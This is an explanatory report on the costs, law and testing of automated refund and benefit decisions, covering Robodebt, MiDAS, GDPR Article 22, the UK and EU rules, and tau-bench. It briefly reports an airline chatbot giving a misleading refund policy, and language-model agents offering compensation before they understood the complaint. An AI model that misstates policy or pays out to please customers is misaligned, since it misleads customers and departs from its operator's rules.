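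A customer says that the box for her phone arrived empty, and the system recommends refusing a refund because her claim resembles earlier frauds. A reviewer with 40 minutes could check the parcel weight the courier recorded. Suppose 10 of every 100 such refusals are wrong and reviewers correct four of them. Review then saves $4,000 and costs $2,000 per 100 cases. But if reviewers also accept three fraudulent claims at $900 each, the saving falls to $1,300, which is less than the cost of review.

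The benefit example shows how easily someone could misuse the rule. Suppose the family wins an appeal after three months and receives the full $3,600 in arrears. The family was still harmed by whatever happened during those three months, and the $6,000 in the table is a guess at that harm. An agency that counted only money would leave it out and conclude that a wrongful stop costs almost nothing. It may be more useful to work backwards from the cost of the review. If a $60 review prevents one wrongful stop in every 100 cases, dropping it makes sense on cost grounds only if a wrongful stop does less than $6,000 of harm. An agency would find that hard to argue for a family that might be evicted. It may also owe the family a human decision regardless of cost, as the next section explains.

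### Approvals before denials

A common proposal is to automate approvals and keep human review for denials. The organisation that chose to automate bears most of the cost of a wrong approval and can spread it over thousands of claims. A wrong denial falls on one claimant, who had no say in that choice and may not be able to bear the loss.

Most of the savings also usually come from approvals. Suppose the retailer's system recommends approving 8,500 of the month's 10,000 claims. Automating those approvals saves $17,000 of the $20,000 review budget. At $60 per wrong approval, this saves money overall as long as it adds fewer than about 3.3 wrong approvals per 100 of these claims. The remaining $3,000 pays for reviewing the 1,500 claims that might be denied.

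The middle stage of AWS's benefits proposal follows this pattern. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for humanitarian aid, under which a system may queue households for a person to consider but may never reject anyone itself. The rule is an ethical commitment, and Nowak tested the model only on a synthetic population, so the results can't show whether the rule protects real applicants.

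Generous approval could invite fraud. The retailer measured its wrong approvals while a person was reviewing every claim, which may have deterred some fraud. Once fraudsters learn that claims under $200 are approved without review, they can file claims for $190. The rate of wrong approvals could then rise well above 3.3 per 100, and the average loss would rise with it. The retailer can limit this risk by capping claims per customer and checking some approvals at random. A later section gives figures on how much fraud to expect.

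A wrong approval can also harm claimants. It may leave the recipient with a debt and, if the budget is fixed, it can take money from a household that qualifies. Nowak cites Novissi, an aid programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to look for the poorest 29% of households. In the rural evaluation, 53% of eligible households missed out, and 53% of the households selected were not eligible. The two figures match because the programme selected as many households as were eligible, so each one wrongly included took a place from one wrongly left out. The government's alternative of choosing by area would have missed 55% to 67% of eligible households, so the phone-based system was not necessarily the worse choice.

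The last objection concerns delay. A family that waits eight weeks for a correct approval goes without the same amount of money as one that is wrongly refused and reinstated after eight weeks. Automating approvals helps the families whose claims pass, but the others still wait for a person. If the agency cuts reviewers as fast as it automates, that wait may grow until it amounts to a refusal, so Nowak's rule protects applicants only if there are still reviewers to work through the queue.

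The case for automating approvals first is strong for small refunds, where the retailer bears the cost of a wrong approval. It is weaker for benefits, where the recipient can end up owing the overpayment as a debt. "Approval" also has to mean paying the full claim, because a partial payment is a partial denial. A demand for repayment is an adverse decision too, even though nobody has applied for anything.

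### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme of this last kind. The government demanded money from people it said had received too much in benefits in earlier years.

Before 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services checked recipients' declared income against tax records. It selected about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, obtained pay details from the employer. From 2015, the department asked recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the department divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt. After the full online launch in September 2016, it sent about 20,000 notices a week.

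This averaging was often wrong for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her income averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. But the law based her entitlement on her earnings in each fortnight, which were zero in the second half, so averaging would make a correct payment look like an overpayment.

Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun points out, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The Royal Commission, the official inquiry into the scheme, described its fixed business rules as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

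The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it was reason enough not to use averaging without other evidence. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond. Averaging was supposed to be a last resort, but by January 2017 the department had used it to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system.

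In a statistic similar to the retailer's agreement rate, the department reported that about 80% of the initial letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. This figure could not show how often the letters were right or wrong, because a person who had moved house and never seen the letter could also end up with a debt. Critics nevertheless called the remaining 20% an error rate.

Sun sums up the Commission's message as a need for a human in the loop, but the scheme's history suggests that this would not have been enough. Staff also relied on averaging in the manual version, which began in July 2015. In 2017 the minister added a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging, yet the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts in the three financial years from mid-2017. People were following the same faulty rule as the software. One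 compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, who failed to engage with them.

Appeals did not stop the Robodebt scheme either. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging, and few outsiders could see the pattern because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, after two Federal Court cases. By then the scheme had run for more than four years, and almost three years had passed since newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing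 significant first-level decisions and letting independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions.

Beach records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two court settlements, so most of it appears to be money the government was never entitled to collect.

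### Michigan and the Netherlands

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency launched MiDAS, a system that automated findings of fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with those of their employers. When the records differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer checked. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud, and she then owed the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Like Robodebt, MiDAS used fixed rules. Court records describe a formula that spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt spread earnings across fortnights.

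The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after almost two years. The state later reviewed the cases and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings that involved staff. In total, the state had made more than 40,000 false findings of fraud, including nearly 10,000 that involved staff. Staff may have prevented some errors, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates does not measure the effect of human review.

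In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority stopped payments to parents it suspected of fraud and demanded that they repay whole years of benefits, sometimes because a parent could not document a small part of the childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones without knowing what had produced the scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

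Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 over more than 200 families whose payments it had stopped in 2014. A parliamentary committee did not report on the wider affair until December 2020, and it faulted lawmakers and judges as well as officials. Staff used the model to help decide whom to suspect, but much of the damage came from the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which officials applied and courts upheld until 2019.

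Keeping a caseworker in charge does not remove these risks. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines another Dutch system, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises municipal caseworkers. Legal experts check the software's rules, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The study's eight participants, from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups, still helped identify wrongful denials and applicants' inability to contest them as hazards.

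## Where the law requires a person

The law can require a human check even when the check costs more than it saves. It can require a person's involvement in several ways, but most of them still let an organisation decide ordinary cases automatically.

### Four duties

"Human oversight" can refer to any of four legal duties, which have different consequences for an organisation that wants to remove a human review step.

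| Duty | Example | Would dropping the checkpoint breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person must decide the case | Eligibility for SNAP food aid | Yes |
| A person must be able to intervene | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Not if trained staff can still monitor, override and stop the system |
| The customer can ask for a person afterwards | Significant automated decisions in the UK | No, but the organisation must then offer that review |
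| The organisation answers for the result | Contract, consumer and negligence law | No, because this duty is the same with or without a reviewer |

Suppose the retailer stops having staff review refund claims for damaged lamps. If the law required a person to decide, every automated refusal would be unlawful, however accurate the system. If the law only let customers ask for a person afterwards, the refusals would be lawful, but the retailer would need staff with the power to reopen them.

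Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, identifies two roles for human review in UK data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and an organisation may also have to provide it to comply. An organisation that removes review before the decision may therefore have to add it afterwards.

### GDPR Article 22

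The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general rule that a person must decide. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal effect on someone or "similarly significantly" affect them. It prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

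An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. European regulators read "necessary" narrowly, so the retailer's saving of $20,000 a month would probably not be enough to make automation necessary.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. In that case, a lender had refused a customer a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only supplied scores. Without the ruling, companies could easily avoid Article 22 by having one produce a score and another act on it, with each saying that the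 other had decided. The customer might also be unable to get an explanation of the score, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender might not be able to.

The same reasoning could apply to a supplier that sells fraud scores to the retailer, if the retailer refuses large claims whenever the score is high. The Court did not say how closely a company must follow a score before the company "draws strongly" on it. A 98% agreement rate would be relevant evidence but would not settle the question.

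In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. It treated the case as one about automated decisions under Article 22, so a small monthly sum does not by itself exempt a decision from that article.

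### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now replaced Article 22. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

The new rules are in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*:

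- **Article 22A** defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect.
- **Article 22B** restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. It also bars automation that relies on "recognised legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data.
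- **Article 22C** requires four safeguards for other significant automated decisions as well. The person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- **Article 22D** lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought the change into force on 5 February 2026. The old Article 22 still governs earlier decisions.

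The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the final version will replace its older guidance and inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described that code as forthcoming in November. Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) gave spring 2027 as the date for the ICO's guidance on AI agents.

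The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) takes a narrow view of what counts as a decision in automated decision-making (ADM). Under the draft, a system that applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's rule to accept only certain payment cards, has not necessarily made a decision of its own. On this reading, software that refuses every refund claim filed after 30 days may fall outside the new articles, while a system that compares a photograph with the customer's past claims falls inside them if the effect is significant. This could leave a gap, because a fixed formula can also do serious harm, as Robodebt did.

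Whether an effect is significant depends partly on the person. The same draft lists financial circumstances and access to essential services among the factors to consider, and notes that a decision with little impact on most people could seriously affect someone at risk. An organisation that cannot confidently identify the people a decision will seriously affect should apply the safeguards to everyone.

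### Meaningful human involvement

A reviewer's involvement counts only if the review could change the result. The ICO's draft says the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in its decisions.

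Under this test, a reviewer who always agrees with the system is meaningfully involved if she checks the records and would overrule the system if they contradicted its decision, but not if she only clicks "accept". The idea predates the new Act. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises earlier guidance that reviewers must not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation.

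The ICO has compared this test with how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers told the ICO that the tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that managers often gave low-scoring candidates little or no attention. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, even though the manager makes the final click.

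One queue can therefore contain both kinds of decision. If the retailer's reviewers study large approvals but confirm denials without examining them, the denials may legally count as automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

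An organisation with token reviewers may already be making automated decisions without the safeguards they require. The ICO says employers can fix this either by involving a person meaningfully in every decision or by accepting that the decisions are automated and applying the safeguards. A UK retailer could move closer to compliance by dropping a token check and offering a proper review on request. A retailer in the EU would also need one of Article 22's exceptions if the decisions were significant.

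### Review at the customer's request

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens before a decision, from human *intervention*, which a person can request after an automated one. The reviewer who intervenes needs authority, training and access to the facts the system used, and must consider anything the customer adds. If a customer says the courier crushed her parcel, repeating the system's reasons would not be enough.

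Spot checks do not satisfy this duty either, because the customer does not start them. The retailer can still sample its automated decisions to look for errors, but a customer who asks for a person must get a review of her own case. The retailer must normally respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The ICO advises organisations to track the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

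A process that provides the legally required human review can still treat some groups worse than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that withholds uncertain predictions from staff, who then decide those cases unaided. People from under-represented groups may get more uncertain predictions, and so more manual reviews and longer waits. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They think it is legally safer to show staff every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, although they are unsure whether the flags would improve decisions. An agency that automates confident cases and queues the rest for staff could create the same unequal delays.

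### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(a), as quoted by Nowak, covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to reduce, revoke or reclaim such support. It does not cover a retailer's refund system, or a charity's system for its own aid unless the charity is acting for a public authority.

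Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

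Neither article requires a person to approve each benefit decision. This omission appears deliberate, because Article 14 does require two people to verify certain biometric identifications. An agency could therefore remove a checkpoint and still comply with the AI Act if its staff could monitor the system and intervene. It would also need a legal basis under GDPR Article 22 for the automated decisions.

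Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this would be easy to enforce. Proving that bias affected a decision would require showing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and many cases have no agreed answer.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so it might not apply at all to a formula like Robodebt's.

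### Food aid and Medicaid in the United States

The Food and Nutrition Act, which governs SNAP, requires that the state staff who certify households' eligibility be hired and employed under civil service standards, known as a merit system. Federal regulations generally bar volunteers and other people outside the agency from interviewing or certifying applicants. The US Department of Agriculture has long read these rules, which do not mention AI, as reserving the eligibility decision for merit staff.

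Under that reading, software can collect records and recommend an outcome, but a staff member must make the decision. The later stages of the AWS proposal, in which a software agent approves routine SNAP renewals on its own, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Under federal rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a state may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency whose staff are employed on a merit basis. It cannot delegate them to a software supplier. States must also renew coverage without asking the recipient for anything when they can do so from reliable data they already hold. Many states use software to complete these renewals. If the data do not confirm that a recipient still qualifies, the agency must ask them for information before ending their coverage.

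Both programmes require written notice of a refusal, with reasons and an explanation of how to request a hearing. An agency that plans to cut or stop existing support must normally send the notice at least ten days in advance. People can have up to 90 days to request a hearing, which is conducted by an official who was not directly involved in the original decision. If they request it before the cut takes effect, their support usually continues in the meantime, though they may have to repay it if they lose. New applicants have no support to continue, so those wrongly denied go without help while they wait.

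In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution requires a state to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. A state that automated more of its decisions would still need people to hold those hearings.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a widely discussed ruling on who is responsible for an automated system's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

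Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle. The airline lost even though its employees had looked at the claim.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but the tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The airline's defence based on its contract terms failed because it did not file a copy of them.

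The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay CA$812.02, consisting of CA$650.88 in damages, CA$36.14 in interest and CA$125 in fees. The award was CA$20 too low because the tribunal made two arithmetic errors. Moffatt had correctly calculated the difference between the fares paid and two CA$380 fares as CA$880.36, but the tribunal changed it to CA$870.36. It later made another CA$10 error when adding up the reduced fare.

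The ruling has limited weight as precedent. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as a quasi-judicial body that hears certain claims of up to CA$5,000, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares it to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling. The airline also barely argued its case and did not file its contract, so a company that did might do better. The dispute concerned wrong information from a chatbot, so it did not test whether a system may refuse a refund by itself.

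The principle behind the ruling is nevertheless ordinary, and regulators apply it to newer systems. In October 2026 the ICO warned that an AI agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The retailer would be responsible for a wrong refusal whether an AI agent, a human reviewer or both made the decision.

### Promises and access to a person

A company can also bind itself to human decisions by promising them. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, patients allege that an algorithm determined when their care should end, although their policy documents said that clinical staff or doctors made coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let their contract claims proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. A retailer whose terms promise that "our team reviews every claim" should change those terms before its team stops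 reviewing every claim.

Some newer laws give customers access to a person. Under an EU directive that has applied since June 2026, consumers who buy financial services online can ask for a person if the company uses a chatbot or similar tool. The right applies before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A wider Spanish customer service law, passed in December 2025, requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request. Speaking to a person does not guarantee a new decision, because that person may have no power to reverse a refusal.

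### A refund, an account and a benefit

For most customers, a refused $60 refund is probably too small a loss to count as a significant effect in the EU or the UK, so the retailer could remove human review. This is less certain for a customer who needs the money for food, and the ICO's draft would then point towards offering the safeguards to everyone. In the United States, no general federal law requires a person to decide a shop's refund claims. In all three places, the customer keeps her rights under contract and consumer law, and the retailer cannot avoid them by saying that software made the decision.

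**A closed account with a $2,000 balance.** If the retailer suspects fraud and closes an account, the customer may lose access to $2,000 in store credit. This decision is much more likely to count as significant. The ICO gives freezing a bank account as an example of one that can. A UK retailer could automate the closure if it offered the four safeguards and met the other data protection rules. An EU retailer would also need the decision to fall under one of Article 22's exceptions. It might struggle to show that automation was necessary if it closed only a few such accounts a month, since a person could easily check them. Paying out the balance would reduce the harm, but perhaps not enough for someone who used the account to earn a living. American law has no equivalent general rule, although financial accounts have their own rules.

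Refusing a benefit has a legal effect whatever the amount. An agency in an EU country would usually need a national law that authorises it to automate the decision, and from December 2027 it must also meet the AI Act's oversight duties if its system is high-risk. In the UK, the Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make many benefit decisions, but an agency that used one would have to give claimants the Article 22C safeguards, and also satisfy Article 22B if the decision relied on medical records. A SNAP agency has the least freedom, because under the federal government's long-standing interpretation, it could not remove the staff member who makes the decision just because its system had a low error rate.

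## What counts as a correct decision, and how to test for it

A retailer has to define a correct decision before it can measure how often its system makes one. If it counts only wrong approvals and wrong denials, it will miss failures to meet its legal duties to give notice, reasons or access to a person, because those duties concern how it reaches a decision rather than the result.

### Outcome, procedure, consistency and fairness

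Suppose the lamp arrived cracked, the customer reported it on time, and the system refunded $60 to her card. The retailer's policy requires the agent to ask whether she would prefer a replacement and to confirm the amount and the card with her before paying. The outcome was right because the policy entitled her to the money, but the procedure was wrong because the system skipped both steps.

This customer may not care, but another might have wanted a new lamp or have closed the card account since ordering. In a benefits office, the missing step could be the notice explaining how to appeal. An agency that left it out could still pay most people correctly, but the people it wrongly refused would not know how to challenge the decision.

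A system should also give the same answer when it receives the same claim twice. If it approves the lamp refund in only four runs out of five, it will refuse some customers whose claims are identical to ones it has paid. Consistency is not enough by itself, since a system that wrongly refuses the claim every time is also consistent.

Fair treatment depends on how errors are distributed across groups. Suppose a retailer wrongly denies 200 of 10,000 claims, a rate of 2%. Those errors could include 80 of the 8,000 claims written in English (1%) and 120 of the 2,000 written in other languages (6%). The retailer would notice the difference only if it calculated the rate for each group.

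It should record these failures separately because they need different fixes. Software could be made to block a payment until the customer confirms, which would prevent the skipped step but would not help a system that misreads dark photographs.

### Making reference answers

To count wrong outcomes, the retailer needs a trustworthy answer for each test claim, called a reference answer. The written policy rarely supplies one directly. For example, the rule "Report damage within 30 days" leaves unclear whether the period starts with the order or the delivery, and whether a photograph of a crushed box is enough. Someone with authority over the policy should therefore write down how to interpret it, and date the document so that reviewers know which claims it covers. This interpretation cannot override the customer's rights under consumer law.

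Two blind reviewers then decide each claim without seeing each other's answer. A third reviewer decides the claims they disagree on. If the policy does not settle a claim, the third reviewer says so instead of picking an answer.

Suppose the retailer does this for 500 claims and the first two reviewers agree on 460, or 92%. Two people who each approved 85% of claims at random would agree on about 75% of them, so 92% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. The third reviewer decides 25 of the other 40 claims and finds that the policy does not give an answer for the remaining 15. If the system gets 15 of the 485 settled claims wrong, its error rate is 3.1%. Had the reviewers forced an answer on the 15 unsettled claims, the rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 6%, depending on which answers they chose. Those claims are a reason to clarify the policy, and until it is clarified they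 are a poor basis for judging the system.

Two reviewers can also share a mistake. Robodebt's compliance staff could have agreed on every debt they calculated by averaging and still been wrong. Having someone who knows the law check the interpretation of the rules guards against this better than adding a third reviewer with the same training.

### Past decisions and customer satisfaction

The retailer's thousands of old claims are a good source of test cases, as long as reviewers decide them afresh instead of using the original decisions as reference answers. If staff saw the system's recommendation before deciding, their decisions include the errors they let through, so the system in the 1,000-error example would appear 98% accurate instead of 90%. Decisions from before the system existed avoid this problem, but they include staff mistakes and unrecorded favours, and some follow policies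 that no longer apply.

Customers' reactions don't show whether a decision was correct either. Someone who wrongly receives $60 will probably be pleased, and someone whose claim the retailer correctly refuses may be angry. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simulated complaints in five industries. Another language model played the customer, who could accept the proposed resolution or give up, and a third scored how well the tested model had handled the complaint.

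In retail, customers accepted Qwen3-32B's resolution in 94% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in 86%. But DeepSeek's handling scored higher, at 3.7 out of 5 against 3.3, and Qwen's average offer of discretionary compensation was 63% larger. Ng and colleagues found that agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. Higher acceptance did not always come with lower quality, since GPT-5 had the highest figures for both in retail. But a retailer that rewarded its system for satisfying customers could end up with one that pays compensation too readily.

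### Shadow mode

Reference answers to old claims show how the system would have performed in the past. Shadow mode tests it on current claims before it can affect anyone:

1. The retailer fixes the version of the system, its instructions and the policy, so that all the results describe the same system.
2. It sends the system a copy of each incoming claim. The system can read records but cannot pay or contact the customer.
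3. Staff decide the same claims without seeing the recommendation, and their decisions take effect.
4. The retailer stores both answers, together with the records available at the time.
5. Reference reviewers decide every claim on which the two answers differ and a random sample of those on which they match.
6. The retailer counts wrong approvals and wrong denials separately, for the system and for the staff.

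Suppose the system and the staff differ on 120 of 2,000 claims. The reference reviewers find that the system was right on 70 of these and the staff on 45, while the policy does not settle the other five. They also check 300 of the 1,880 matching claims and find three where both were wrong, which suggests about 19 such errors among all the matching claims. That gives about 64 errors for the system (45 + 19, or 3.2%) and about 89 for the staff (70 + 19, or 4.5%). An estimate based on three errors is very uncertain, as the next section explains, but without the sample the retailer would have missed the shared errors.

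Shadow mode can't test how the system handles a conversation with a customer. If the system would have asked her for a second photograph, she never receives the request, so the system has to decide from whatever the staff collected. The retailer also can't see whether the system would have paid the same refund twice, because the system makes no payments in shadow mode.

Customers' behaviour may also change once the system takes over, because fraudsters have no reason to adapt to a system that does not yet approve anything. A test lasting a few weeks will probably miss a fault that occurs once in several years, and it provides little evidence about versions the supplier releases later. The retailer also saves no staff time while the test runs.

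### tau-bench and repeated attempts

Developers can test an agent in conversations with simulated customers. Tau-bench, from the customer-service software company Sierra, is a widely used test of this kind. *CAST* (2026) describes its original retail part as an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 software tools, seven of which can change records, and 115 tasks that include returns, exchanges and cancellations. In the later version, tau2-bench, each task has a written service policy, a customer played by a language model and an annotated solution, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026).

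*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, explains that an agent passes if it leaves the database exactly as the annotated solution would and tells the customer every required fact. In this version a language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its verdict does not count towards the score.

tau-bench's creators also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. To estimate the measure, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and average this fraction over all tasks:

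pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For a task with three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 50% and pass^4 is zero.

Attempts at a task are seldom independent in this sense, because some tasks are harder than others. In *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of single attempts at the retail tasks and had a pass^4 of 60%. Its pass^4 would have been about 41% if every task had carried the same 20% risk of failure, and 80% if the model had always failed the same fifth of the tasks. The actual result lies between the two, so the failures were partly concentrated in particular tasks. A retailer can look for what those tasks have in common and send similar claims to a person.

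An agent's score can depend heavily on how success is measured. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* counts a task as passed if the agent succeeds in at least three of four runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 95% on that measure, but 66% on pass^4, which requires all four runs to succeed. A retailer normally decides each claim once, so the single-attempt rate of 90% is the relevant measure of the share of claims it would get right.

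### Task errors and recent scores

tau-bench's own reference answers have needed repair. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks warns of known problems in 24 of the 50, such as incorrect answers, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Sierra has since adopted many corrections from users, but Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, still found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid when they translated the test into Japanese. In one kind of faulty task, the customer's instructions did not say which of several payment cards to use, but the answer key accepted only one, so an agent could pass only by luck. A retailer's reference reviewers would have put such a case in the unsettled category.

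Yano and colleagues also found a scoring flaw in tau-bench, which treated empty replies and malformed tool requests as technical faults, retried them, and left out any attempt where they persisted. Counting these attempts as failures lowered the airline score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 93.3% to 28.7%, but made little difference to the strongest models' scores. Similarly, a retailer testing a system in shadow mode will overestimate its accuracy if it leaves out every claim on which the system crashes.

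With that flaw fixed but the invalid tasks still included, Yano and colleagues report these success rates for the English version, averaged over three attempts:

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 80.7% | 87.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.9% | 86.7% |

Claude Fable 5, tested only in Japanese, scored 84.5% on retail tasks and 90.7% on airline tasks. These scores are close to the roughly 85% that Sierra reports for the best text models of an earlier generation, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the versions of the test differ. The invalid tasks and mistakes by the simulated customers both lower scores. GLM-5.2 failed 63 attempts at the Japanese retail tasks, and a language model that reviewed these failures attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent.

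Comparing results in the two languages also gives a rough test of equal treatment. On retail tasks that needed no repair, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 85.8% of English attempts and 71.3% of Japanese ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better in Japanese. Some of the difference between languages may come from the simulated customer, which followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese. Still, a retailer that serves customers in two languages has good reason to test both.

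### Reliability across 15 models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined repeated attempts more closely. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 airline tasks without known errors, and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. They ran every task five times, and also reworded the requests, changed the data format and made some tools fail.

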